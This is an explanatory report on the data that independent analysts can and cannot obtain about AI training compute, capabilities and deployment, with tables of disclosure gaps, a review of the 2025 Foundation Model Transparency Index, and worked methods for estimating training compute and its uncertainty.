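# Data access for independent analysts of AI progress: what is public, what is withheld, and how the gaps distort measured trends

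## What do outside analysts measure, and what data do they need?

AI progress is the improvement over time in what AI systems can do. Researchers who measure it want to know how fast it is going, what drives it, and how far the systems have spread into ordinary use. Some of these researchers work for the companies that build the systems, while independent analysts are people or groups who do not. Governments, investors and forecasters rely on the independent analysts' numbers, but the companies control most of the data the analysts want. A developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic knows how much computing power trained each of its models, what its unreleased models can do, and how customers use its products. Outsiders know some of this, estimate some of it, and cannot find out the rest.

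### The analysts and the people who use their numbers

Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected data on a few hundred models, according to its *Making sense of AI*. Its public database now covers over 3,700 models, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* describes it as the largest of its kind. Our World in Data, a site with ties to the University of Oxford that charts long-run global trends, republishes part of the database for general readers in *Notable AI models*.

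METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that runs its own tests on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. It aims to find out whether developers are on track to lose control of these agents.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the *AI Index*, a yearly collection of statistics. A separate Stanford group, the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), works with researchers at MIT and Princeton on *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which measures openness rather than progress by scoring developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Xiong, Liang and Bommasani, 2025) describes the latest edition, which added indicators on how companies acquire training data and how people use the products.

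This work has a wide readership. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) listed citations by the US Federal Reserve, the International Energy Agency and the *Financial Times*, and paid consultations for the UK AI Security Institute, the EU AI Office and the investment firms Sequoia Capital and Bridgewater Associates. Some readers use the figures directly in their own models. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, told Epoch that the project had used Epoch's data to set the assumed rate of software progress in a forecast. The sources also share data and collaborate. Our World in Data's chart of training compute uses Epoch's data, and the AI Index and Epoch have worked together on a report about the cost of AI development. A gap in one database can therefore affect several publications that look independent.

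All of these groups have ties to the companies they study. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, a mathematics test for AI models. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, although most of the institute's money comes from donors, chiefly the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. METR accepts no funding from AI companies but relies on them for access and for substantial free use of their models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sits on the AI Index's steering committee. The groups publish these ties, so readers can allow for them. Disclosure helps less with dependence on access, because an analyst who needs a company's cooperation has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

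### Inputs

Inputs are the chips, computing power, data and money used to build AI systems. To see which figures matter, it helps to know how a company makes a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. Developers break text into tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters after each round to reduce the error. Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model attempts tasks that a program or a person can score, such as programming exercises, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference is the use of the finished model, for example to answer a customer's question. It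 also uses computing power but doesn't change the parameters.

Epoch AI uses Meta's Llama 2 70B as the worked example in its database documentation because Meta described the model unusually well. The model has 70 billion parameters, and Meta pretrained it on 2 trillion tokens. An analyst can estimate how much arithmetic the training took from those two numbers alone.

The unit for that arithmetic is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The figure in Epoch's database includes both pretraining and later training stages.

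Training compute leaves out most of what happens before a company commits to a design and starts the final training run, which produces the model itself. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists this earlier work: companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data (artificial training material, often the output of another model), test ideas, and train models that they never release. The computing power for all of this is research compute. Two companies could finish with identical models and identical final runs even if one had used ten times as much research compute as the other.

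Analysts could settle most questions about inputs if companies disclosed the training compute of each model, with pretraining and reinforcement learning counted separately, and their research compute over the same period. A token count and a description of the training data would settle much of the rest. Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina (2026) argue in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, an article for Our World in Data, that companies already hold the training-compute figures and could publish them immediately. Without those figures, analysts rely on outside evidence. Epoch AI follows chip sales and company finances, and monitors data centres through satellite images and building permits. Such records can show roughly how much computing capacity a company has, but not which model used it.

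### Capabilities

Capabilities are what the models can do. Analysts mostly measure them with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. METR focuses on work done at a computer, from small edits to a program to fully autonomous AI research.

A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because its scores no longer distinguish the best models once they get nearly everything right. A capability index avoids this problem by combining scores from many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose an older model has scores on tests A and B, and a newer one has scores on tests B and C. Test B shows how the two models compare, so an analyst can work out how hard C is relative to A. With enough overlapping tests, an analyst can place every model on the same scale, including models that have no tests in common. Epoch publishes one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

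How much an outsider can test depends on how the company releases the model. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines for as long as they like. A closed model stays on the company's servers, and outsiders use it through an app or an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Outsiders can test an internal model, which a company has built and may use itself but has not released, only if the company invites them to. Anyone can also count an open-weight model's parameters, but the download may not include any record of the tokens or operations used to train it.

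Analysts care most about frontier models, which are among the most capable in existence at a given date and may well include models that companies use only internally. To track them, analysts would most need dated test results for every strong model each company has trained, released or not, with the conditions of each test. Missing figures can also make it hard to tell which models are at the frontier. Epoch's database uses the label "frontier" for models that ranked in the top five by training compute when they were released, which requires knowing or estimating that compute.

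Analysts combine input figures and capability scores to measure algorithmic progress, the improvement that gives more capability from the same training compute. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP reaches a certain score on a capability index this year, and next year another model reaches the same score with a quarter of the compute. The methods have become four times as efficient. To calculate this, an analyst needs a score and a compute figure for both models, but for a closed model the analyst often has only the score.

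Bachler and two co-authors explain why it is useful to separate compute from what they call know-how. More compute requires more chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build, and governments can restrict who buys the chips. Better methods face no such physical limits, so progress that came mostly from know-how could continue very quickly and leave governments little time to react. They compare this distinction with the Industrial Revolution, when output could grow because people worked longer hours or because machines let each worker produce more.

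The division is less clear than the comparison implies, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch AI gives this as one of its reasons for tracking data centres. A chip shortage could therefore slow the growth of know-how as well. To estimate by how much, an analyst would want data on the compute used for research, which a company could keep private even if it published the training compute of every model it sells.

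### Deployment

Deployment is the use of finished models: how many people use them and for what, how much they pay, and how much inference this use requires. Epoch collects revenue figures and runs polls on AI use, but polls capture only what people remember and are willing to report. The companies' servers handle every request, so a company that keeps the logs can count requests, measure their length and sort them by task.

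Totals from AI companies' usage logs would settle most questions about deployment if they showed users, tokens and tasks by country and type of customer, and if every company defined a user the same way. Analysts would not need to read the conversations. They would also want figures on the companies' use of models for their own work, which public polls don't capture. If an internal model helps write the code and run the experiments for its successor, that use affects how soon the next model arrives.

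### Four states of a datum

How likely an analyst is to get one of these figures depends on what has been done with it so far. Companies publish some of the data, so anyone can read it and check calculations based on it.

Companies show some data to selected outsiders under confidentiality. METR has had arrangements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) lists an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. The public receives the outsider's judgement without all the evidence behind it. METR later assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

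Other data stay entirely inside the company. Some data have never been recorded in a comparable form, so even a company willing to share everything could not supply them. Operation counts are a small example of this problem. Some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, and Our World in Data explains that Epoch converts these to two. Epoch does not correct for numerical precision, although an operation at one precision may be worth more than one at another.

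An imaginary model shows how facts about a single product can fall into different states. Heron is a closed model that its developer released in autumn 2026. It is smaller than a related, stronger internal model, and the developer let one outside evaluator test both before the launch.

| Fact about Heron | State | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Release date, price, scores on a dozen benchmarks | Published | The company wants customers to see them |
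| Number of weekly users | Published | The chief executive announced it at the launch |
| Test results of the stronger internal model | Shown to selected outsiders | The evaluator may publish only a summary |
| Test results with the safety filters off | Shown to selected outsiders | The company fears that the details would help attackers |
| Number of parameters and of pretraining tokens | Known only inside the company | Rivals could infer parts of the design |
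| Training compute, by stage | Known only inside the company | The engineers have logs, and nobody requires the company to publish them |
| Tokens processed per day, by country and task | Known only inside the company | The figures would reveal which markets are growing |
| Research compute that led to Heron | Never recorded in comparable form | The same experiments also served an abandoned model and Heron's successor |
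| Working hours that Heron saves its users | Never recorded in comparable form | Customers measure this in different ways or not at all |

Some of these entries need qualification. Heron's user count is public, but it is hard to compare with a rival's if the rival counts monthly users. Withheld facts can also become public. If the company released Heron's weights, anyone could count the parameters, though the release wouldn't reveal the training compute. A stock-market listing can bring out financial data. Denain and Wu could study research spending at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both disclosed it when they went public in January 2026.

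Heron's developer could publish the model's training compute in an afternoon, if it chose to or a law required it. Publishing the research compute behind Heron would take longer, because developers would first have to agree on how to divide an experiment's compute among the models that benefited from it. They would then have to apply that rule while the experiments were running, since assigning chip-hours to models afterward would be largely guesswork.

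## Which data are public, and which are withheld?

Outsiders know most about what AI companies buy and sell, because other parties take part in those transactions. Chip makers report revenue, data-centre builders apply for permits, and customers can test the products they pay for. Much less is public about how a company uses chips to develop a model. The table lists eight kinds of data, with the best public source for each, the gaps in that source, and who holds the missing figures.

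| Data | Best public source | What is missing | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Epoch AI's model database | Developers' own figures for the leading models, and even estimates for most recent ones | Developers and a few regulators |
| Parameters and training data | Developers' technical reports, and the files of open-weight models | Parameter counts and dataset sizes of the strongest closed models; the contents of most training sets | Developers |
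| Research compute | Epoch AI's estimates of each developer's total capacity | The share that goes to experiments, and its division among models | Developers |
| Chips and data centres | Epoch AI's databases of chip sales and data centres | Which chips trained which model, and for how long | Chip makers, cloud companies and developers |
| Benchmark scores | Epoch AI's benchmark database | Overlap between the test questions and the training data | Developers |
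| Internal models | Charts that developers choose to publish, and reports by evaluators they invite | Most test results, and the number of such models | Developers and, in part, the evaluators |
| Usage | Epoch AI's polls and its panel of ChatGPT users | Totals by country, task and type of customer | Developers, and cloud companies that resell their models |
| Finances | Stock-market filings, and Epoch AI's database of AI companies | The cost of individual models | Developers and their investors |

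Epoch AI is named in six of the eight rows. If it makes a mistake or stops collecting a series, there is often no second public source to check against.

### The main gaps, by type of data

Records of chips and money are the most complete. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that about 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China. Spending figures exist for individual companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, You puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure spending at almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

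None of these figures is broken down by model, and analysts can learn little about any single developer from the global ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. Chip sales could therefore rise steeply for a year while most of the new capacity went to companies that train no frontier models.

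Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* gives computing capacity for individual developers in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. OpenAI's capacity grew from about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 to 1.7 million in 2025. Press and company figures suggest that OpenAI divided its 2025 capacity roughly evenly between serving users and research and development. The research and development half includes final training runs as well as experiments, so it is only an upper limit on OpenAI's research compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* goes further by including the company's own snapshot of how it allocates compute.

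OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, parameter count, dataset size or training duration of several of their most resource-intensive systems, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The same report notes that published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. This may be only because the companies with the largest models have stopped reporting theirs.

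Training data is the one input that laws have begun to require companies to disclose, at least in part. California and the European Union both require summaries of what went into a training set, but Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that these leave out the practices and standards that shaped the data. A more basic problem for measuring progress is that a summary can list the kinds of text a company used without giving the number of tokens, which analysts need to estimate compute.

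Benchmark scores are easier to get, because anyone with access to a model can rerun a test. Epoch AI's benchmark database covers more than 40 evaluations, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on Epoch's capability index in November 2026. Outsiders can't easily check whether a model was trained on the test questions, in which case its score partly reflects memorization. Xiong and colleagues found that none of the 13 companies they examined in 2025 adequately disclosed overlap between training data and test questions.

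Outsiders knew almost nothing about labs' internal models until late 2026. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's record of pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, measured before the later training stages. Anthropic's chief science officer responded two weeks later with Anthropic's own record. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that labs rarely share this kind of data. According to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic's chart ends with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2 on overall capability. Outsiders can't run any of the three models to check these results.

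Invited evaluators see more, but they can't always share it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss after Anthropic's redactions. The table shows what sort of evidence exists inside the company, but only to a limited extent, because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

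The best independent record of usage covers one product in one country. Epoch AI holds metadata from the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 American panel members, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, puts the collection at 8.3 million messages.

### Epoch AI's open datasets

The copy of Epoch AI's database that Our World in Data retrieved on 26 November 2026 contains over 3,700 models, dating back to the 1950s. An overview on Epoch's website gives a count of over 3,200, apparently from an earlier date. Each entry records the model's developer and publication date and, where Epoch can find or estimate them, its parameters, training data, training compute, cost and hardware. Anyone can download the whole database as a spreadsheet file. Its CC BY 4.0 licence permits copying, adaptation and commercial use with credit to Epoch. Companion datasets under the same terms cover more than 500 computing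 clusters and more than 170 types of AI chip.

Most published charts don't use all 3,700 entries. They use the subset that Epoch marks as notable, which means that a model met at least one of five conditions:

- it improved on the state of the art;
- other researchers cited it heavily;
- it had over a million monthly users;
- it had historical significance;
- it cost over a million dollars to train.

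These rules affect what a trend line shows. Citations take time to accumulate, so a model released last month can't qualify through them yet. The million-dollar threshold admits more models as training budgets rise. Companies may also withhold costs and user numbers, and an internal model with no published results is unlikely to meet any of the conditions.

Epoch AI also labels some models "large-scale" and some "frontier". Large-scale models are trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, roughly the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The cut-off for frontier models has varied. A 2025 copy of Epoch's *Data on AI Models* sets it at the top ten by training compute, rather than the top five. Two studies that filter for "frontier models" may therefore count different sets if they use copies downloaded at different times.

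Epoch AI searches existing benchmarks and model repositories for new entries to its database. Its *Tracking large-scale AI models* also describes an automated search for announcements in languages other than English. When a paper states the training compute, staff copy the figure into the database. Otherwise, if they have enough evidence, they estimate it, record the method, and add a confidence label. The least certain estimates may change substantially as new information arrives, so a figure from the database should carry its download date. Epoch AI gave the confidence labels a precise statistical meaning in June 2024, according to the documentation's changelog.

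For some models, analysts can't estimate training compute by any method. Epoch AI warned in its 2024 page *Large-Scale AI Models* that a list limited to models with known compute would leave out Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. Epoch therefore made a separate list of "unconfirmed" models that probably exceeded 10²³ FLOP. Analysts can learn from such a list that a large model exists, but they can't plot the model on a chart of compute.

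### How many notable models have a compute figure

Half of the notable models in Our World in Data's early December 2026 data have no compute figure (Ritchie 2026, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*). Most of the other half have indirect estimates from Epoch, which can be off by a factor of 30 or more, and few have figures from the developers themselves.

Even the small group of reported figures is defined broadly. Epoch sometimes lists several methods for one model's figure, and Our World in Data counts the figure as reported by the developer if any of those methods is a developer's report. It counts all other figures as estimates, including those for a few models for which Epoch hasn't yet recorded a method.

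Ritchie notes that the missing models are mostly frontier models, which matter most for judging the speed of progress. The database is therefore most complete for models that few people now use. A separate timeline of the leading models contains no compute figures from developers, and almost every entry from the last year lacks even a rough estimate.

This is hard to reconcile with Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, which says that outsiders can estimate training compute independently and that it has continued to rise. The two statements can both be true if they refer to different models. The AI Index covers 2025, and estimates exist for some large models from that period. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's overview, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. For the leading models of 2026, outside estimates have largely stopped.

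Anthropic disclosed some of the missing information in early December 2026, when co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute behind its models. According to 机器之心, McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning and other later stages, according to the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

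The statement gives an upper limit for most models, without naming them or giving their actual compute. A model trained on 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would fit it as well as one trained on 9 × 10²⁵. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of model sizes, pointed out in the same thread that Anthropic's strongest lines, Mythos and Fable, could still have used more than 10²⁶. Nobody can use the statement to enter a compute figure for Fable 5.2 in a database.

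Nesov nevertheless revised earlier guesses substantially. For the Opus 4 models, a mid-2020s Claude series, Nesov had assumed training on about 50,000 H100 chips' worth of compute and now thinks 25,000 more likely. Nesov also lowered the guess for the number of parameters active at any one time from 650 billion to 450 billion. An experienced outsider halved a compute estimate because of one imprecise sentence from an insider, which suggests that little evidence supported the earlier figure.

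Ritchie notes that the companies already have to know the figure for each model because regulators ask for it. If the companies published these figures, as Bachler and two co-authors urge, the blank entries for the leading models could be filled with reported figures without being estimated first.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A missing number in Epoch's database may mean a developer withheld it or nobody looked hard enough. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure directly. Xiong and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, giving a point for each item a company disclosed well enough. "Foundation model" is the index's term for a large general-purpose model on which others can build products. The companies were AI21 Labs, Alibaba, Amazon, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, IBM, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI, Writer and xAI.

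The index groups its indicators by stage of a model's life. Thirty-four concern the resources used to build the model, which the index calls upstream, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Nine of the upstream indicators cover compute, and they closely match what an analyst of progress would ask for. One covers the compute used in the final training run, another the total including experiments, and a third how the company divides compute among its teams. The rest cover training time, hardware, the provider of the computers, energy use, carbon emissions and water use.

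The team asked each of 23 companies to report on its flagship model as of May 2025, and seven did. Researchers and an AI agent searched public documents for six others that the team considered too important to omit, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 89.4 percent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then contest the results or supply more information, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

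The average score was 40.69. IBM reached 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies did worst on the upstream items, which cover inputs. They averaged 9.2 out of 34, and half scored 6 or less. Midjourney and Mistral got no upstream points, and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI got at most 3 each. The only upstream item that a large majority disclosed was the name of their compute provider, which 9 of the 13 gave but which is of little use to an analyst.

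IBM's result shows that a company can disclose nearly everything on the list. The highest scores in the three parts of the index were 34, 28 and 33, which add up to IBM's total of 95. IBM must therefore have had the top score in each part and earned all 34 upstream points, including those for final training compute and for total compute with experiments. AI21 Labs, by contrast, reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP for its flagship and the energy used in 2024, but disclosed neither in 2025.

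AI21's withdrawal is better evidence of declining openness than the fall in the index's average score from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, because only 9 of the 100 indicators were the same in both years. Fifty-five were new, and the team made the other 36 by rewriting, splitting or merging older ones. Many became stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, but now has to name the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other indicators became easier to satisfy, including those on data, where the team now asks only about the five largest sources of each kind and a company can earn some points by explaining that a supplier holds the information.

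Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI also entered the list of companies for the first time, all with low or middling scores. The published group averages imply that the 2025 mean would have been roughly 45 without them, so they account for perhaps a quarter of the 18-point fall.

Participation also affects the scores. All 14 companies submitted reports in 2024, and those reports made new information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. That explains much of the earlier rise from 37 to 58. With half as many companies reporting in 2025, some of the gain would have disappeared even if no company had changed what it put on its website. Still, Xiong and colleagues list six companies whose scores fell, by amounts ranging from 2 points at Amazon to 37 at Mistral. Because so many indicators were replaced, those falls reflect both new questions and new behaviour, and the contribution of each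 can't be determined from the totals.

The total score is also a poor guide to whether an analyst can measure a company's progress. Training compute counts for one point, the same as a policy on protecting whistleblowers. A company could gain 20 points on the 36 indicators about use and effects without revealing anything more about how it built the model.

### Open weights, closed models and Chinese developers

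Publishing a model's weights and publishing the record of how it was made are separate decisions. IBM published both for Granite 3.3, the model behind its transparency score of 95. Other open-weight developers published only the weights. Xiong and colleagues report an average score of 81 for IBM and AI21 Labs, and 30 for DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose open models have been far more influential. The group averages imply a score of about 40 for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, whose flagships were all closed. By these scores, the big closed American developers were somewhat more transparent than the best-known open ones.

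Much of that lead comes from documents about use and safety. The closed companies disclose very little about inputs, and Claude Fable 5.2 is a fair current example. Anyone can pay to use it, and its score on Epoch's capability index is public. Kaplan has published the pretraining loss of Anthropic's models, from which specialists can learn something about how well the first stage of training went. Its training compute remains unknown, apart from the company's remark about most of its models. Researchers can therefore test Fable 5.2 extensively but cannot tell whether more compute or better methods made it better than its predecessor.

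Chinese developers often release weights, but what else they disclose varies. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, made the weights of GLM 5.3 public, so researchers could run the model themselves. Bogaart and colleagues report that it built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in a controlled test that others can repeat. Z.ai's stock-market listing also allowed Denain and Wu to study its research spending. Yet the company did not answer when the transparency index's team approached it in 2025. Outsiders therefore have the finished model and some of the accounts, but need other sources to connect the two. Language is a further obstacle, since DeepSeek and Alibaba have published some of their documentation only in Chinese.

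Analysts can get a model's parameter count from open weights, but not the number of tokens it was trained on. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data required by the standard definition of open-source AI. If a developer reports a token count, analysts have to take it on trust.

Open models have also tended to be smaller. An earlier Epoch study of 81 large-scale models found that almost half had downloadable weights, but most of those were trained with between 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP, much less than the largest closed models. The best-documented models were therefore behind the frontier. The capability gap has since narrowed. In a September 2026 ranking that Mozilla reproduces, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

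Developers outside the main competition sometimes disclose more. Mozilla describes a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. With all three, an outsider can count the training tokens directly and check how the developers used them.

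## How do analysts estimate computing power that companies do not report?

Analysts can calculate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. For most leading closed models, at least one of those numbers is missing, so analysts estimate compute from the chips used, the model's test scores or the company's bills instead. These methods require more assumptions, and the resulting estimates range from nearly exact to little better than a guess.

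### Counting the operations

The most direct method uses a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the page of its database documentation on filling in missing values, explains where the 6 comes from. To predict a token, the model multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations per parameter. The training algorithm then works backward through the model to find how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as the prediction, or four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. If the developer trains on the same data several times, the estimate counts every pass.

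Training a model with 10¹¹ parameters (100 billion) on 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens (15 trillion) takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The same calculation gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for Llama 2 70B, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens.

The formula is a shortcut for a longer count, which Epoch also demonstrates, using the model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the design behind today's language models. Adding up the arithmetic layer by layer gives 3.1 × 10⁸ operations to predict one token, and tripling that includes the backward step. The developers ran 300,000 training steps of 25,000 tokens each, so the total is about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the paper's count of 213 million parameters, gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, nearly 40 percent more. Much of the difference comes from tables that convert words into numbers, which contain many parameters but take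 almost no arithmetic to look up. These tables are a small share of much larger models, so the shortcut is closer to the longer count for those models.

Sparse models can cause a much bigger error. A mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Only the active parameters are used in the computation for that token, so the analyst has to use the active count. Suppose a model has 10¹² parameters, of which 10¹¹ are active at a time, and trains on the same 15 trillion tokens. The correct estimate is still 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but using the total parameter count would make it ten times as high. Anyone with an open model's weights and design can check which count applies, but outsiders may know neither count for a closed model.

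Reinforcement learning adds computation that a pretraining token count doesn't cover. Each token the model generates while attempting a task takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on some or all of the attempts requires additional operations. To estimate this computation, an analyst would need to know how many attempts the model made, how long they were, and how many were used for training.

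The formula counts synthetic tokens like any others when a new model trains on them, but it leaves out the computation used to generate them. If an older model with 5 × 10¹¹ active parameters generates 3 trillion tokens of training data, that takes about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the example above. This computation counts as research compute rather than as part of the new model's training compute.

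### Multiplying chips by time

If an analyst knows the hardware but not the model, the calculation is:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised peak speed that it achieves in practice. Chips lose time waiting for data from memory or from one another. Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30 to 50 percent. For example, 20,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, would perform about 5.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP if they ran for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 35 percent utilisation.

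Epoch's example is ImageGPT, an image model from OpenAI. OpenAI wrote that training the large version took roughly 2,500 V100-days, where one V100-day is one Nvidia V100 chip running for a day. It did not report the numerical precision of the calculations. Epoch assumed 16-bit precision because OpenAI was a large company training the model in 2020, and it assumed the chips averaged 30 percent of their peak speed. This gave an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

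The number format matters because chips calculate faster when each number takes up fewer bits. An H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second with 16-bit numbers and about twice that with 8-bit numbers, so an analyst who guesses the wrong format is off by a factor of two. The uncertainty was larger for MedBERT, a medical model that its developers trained for a week on a single V100. They did not report the number format or whether they had used the chip's specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic, and these two unknowns together could change the estimate by a factor of four.

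Utilisation is harder to guess for reinforcement learning, because much of that stage is spent generating answers, which usually uses chips less efficiently than training does. Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35 percent for pretraining on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower memory and connections. For reinforcement learning, the main text of their article gives a range of 5 to 20 percent, but the appendix gives 1 to 10 percent. If the 20,000 chips in the example spent half of their 90 days on reinforcement learning at 5 percent utilisation, the total would fall from 5.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

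Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information. *Please Report Your Compute*, an opinion article in *Communications of the ACM*, also judged this more accurate than using hardware records, though the records can be easier to use for a model with a complicated design. The article reports that profilers, programs that measure what a computer does while it runs, sometimes counted too many operations or too few. It also reports that none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three large AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously. Some figures are therefore missing because researchers had no habit of reporting compute and no reliable standard tool for measuring it, rather than because of commercial secrecy.

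### Working backwards from benchmark scores

When little is known about a model or its hardware, Epoch can estimate its training compute from benchmark scores. Staff collect models with known training compute and known scores on many benchmarks, then fit an S-shaped curve relating score to compute for each benchmark. They use the score of the model with unknown compute to read an estimate off the curve. To check the curves, they hold back some of the scores and see whether the fitted values remain reasonable. They may also combine the estimate with what they know about the developer's chips.

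The strongest models' compute is harder to estimate from test scores because the S-curve flattens near full marks. There, a large increase in compute adds very little to the score, so two models with very different compute can get almost the same score. Analysts can avoid this only by using harder tests.

The method also assumes that the unknown model turned compute into test scores about as efficiently as the reference models did. If a developer's methods have become four times as efficient since the reference models were trained, the analyst will estimate four times the compute actually used. To limit this error in its study of the leading language models of 2024, Epoch AI used only reference models at least roughly as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family.

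Distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers, has a similar effect. The student model can score higher than its own training compute would otherwise allow. Denain and Wu mention that Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting over 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. An analyst who estimated MiniMax's compute from its models' scores could attribute some of the benefit of Anthropic's training to MiniMax's own compute.

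Even accurate estimates of compute based on benchmark scores are unsuitable for studying how scores depend on compute, because the result would partly reflect the relationship assumed in making the estimates. Epoch tells users to exclude them from such studies.

### How wrong an estimate can be

Each of the three confidence labels in Epoch's database stands for a 90 percent interval, so the true value should lie outside that interval about one time in ten.

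| Label | Error in either direction | Interval around an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Up to 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁵ | The developer reported the figure, or the analyst had to assume only the utilisation |
| Likely | Up to 10 times | 10²⁴ to 10²⁶ | The hardware is known, but details such as the number format are missing |
| Speculative | Up to 31 times | 3.2 × 10²³ to 3.1 × 10²⁶ | The analyst had to guess the hardware and the training time within a credible range |

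The interval for a speculative estimate spans a factor of about a thousand. Epoch AI uses OpenAI's GPT-4 as its example, because that estimate depends on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. *Please Report Your Compute* estimated GPT-4's training compute at up to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP soon after the model came out. People have often quoted figures like that without stating the uncertainty.

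A single confidence label covers training compute, parameter count and dataset size, and it reflects whichever of the three is least certain. A model with a well-established compute figure can therefore have a low-confidence label because nobody knows how much data it was trained on.

Errors grow when an analyst multiplies one uncertain number by another. Suppose the analyst knows both the parameters and the tokens within a factor of 3. In the worst case both are three times too high, and the product is nine times too high. That is unlikely if the two errors are independent. If the errors are also lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the combined factor is:

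exp √((ln 3)² + (ln 3)²) ≈ 4.7

A third input with the same uncertainty would raise this to about 6.7. When one input is much less certain than the other, it accounts for most of the combined uncertainty. A factor of 10 combined with a factor of 3 gives about 12.8, so the analyst would gain little by measuring the better-known input more precisely.

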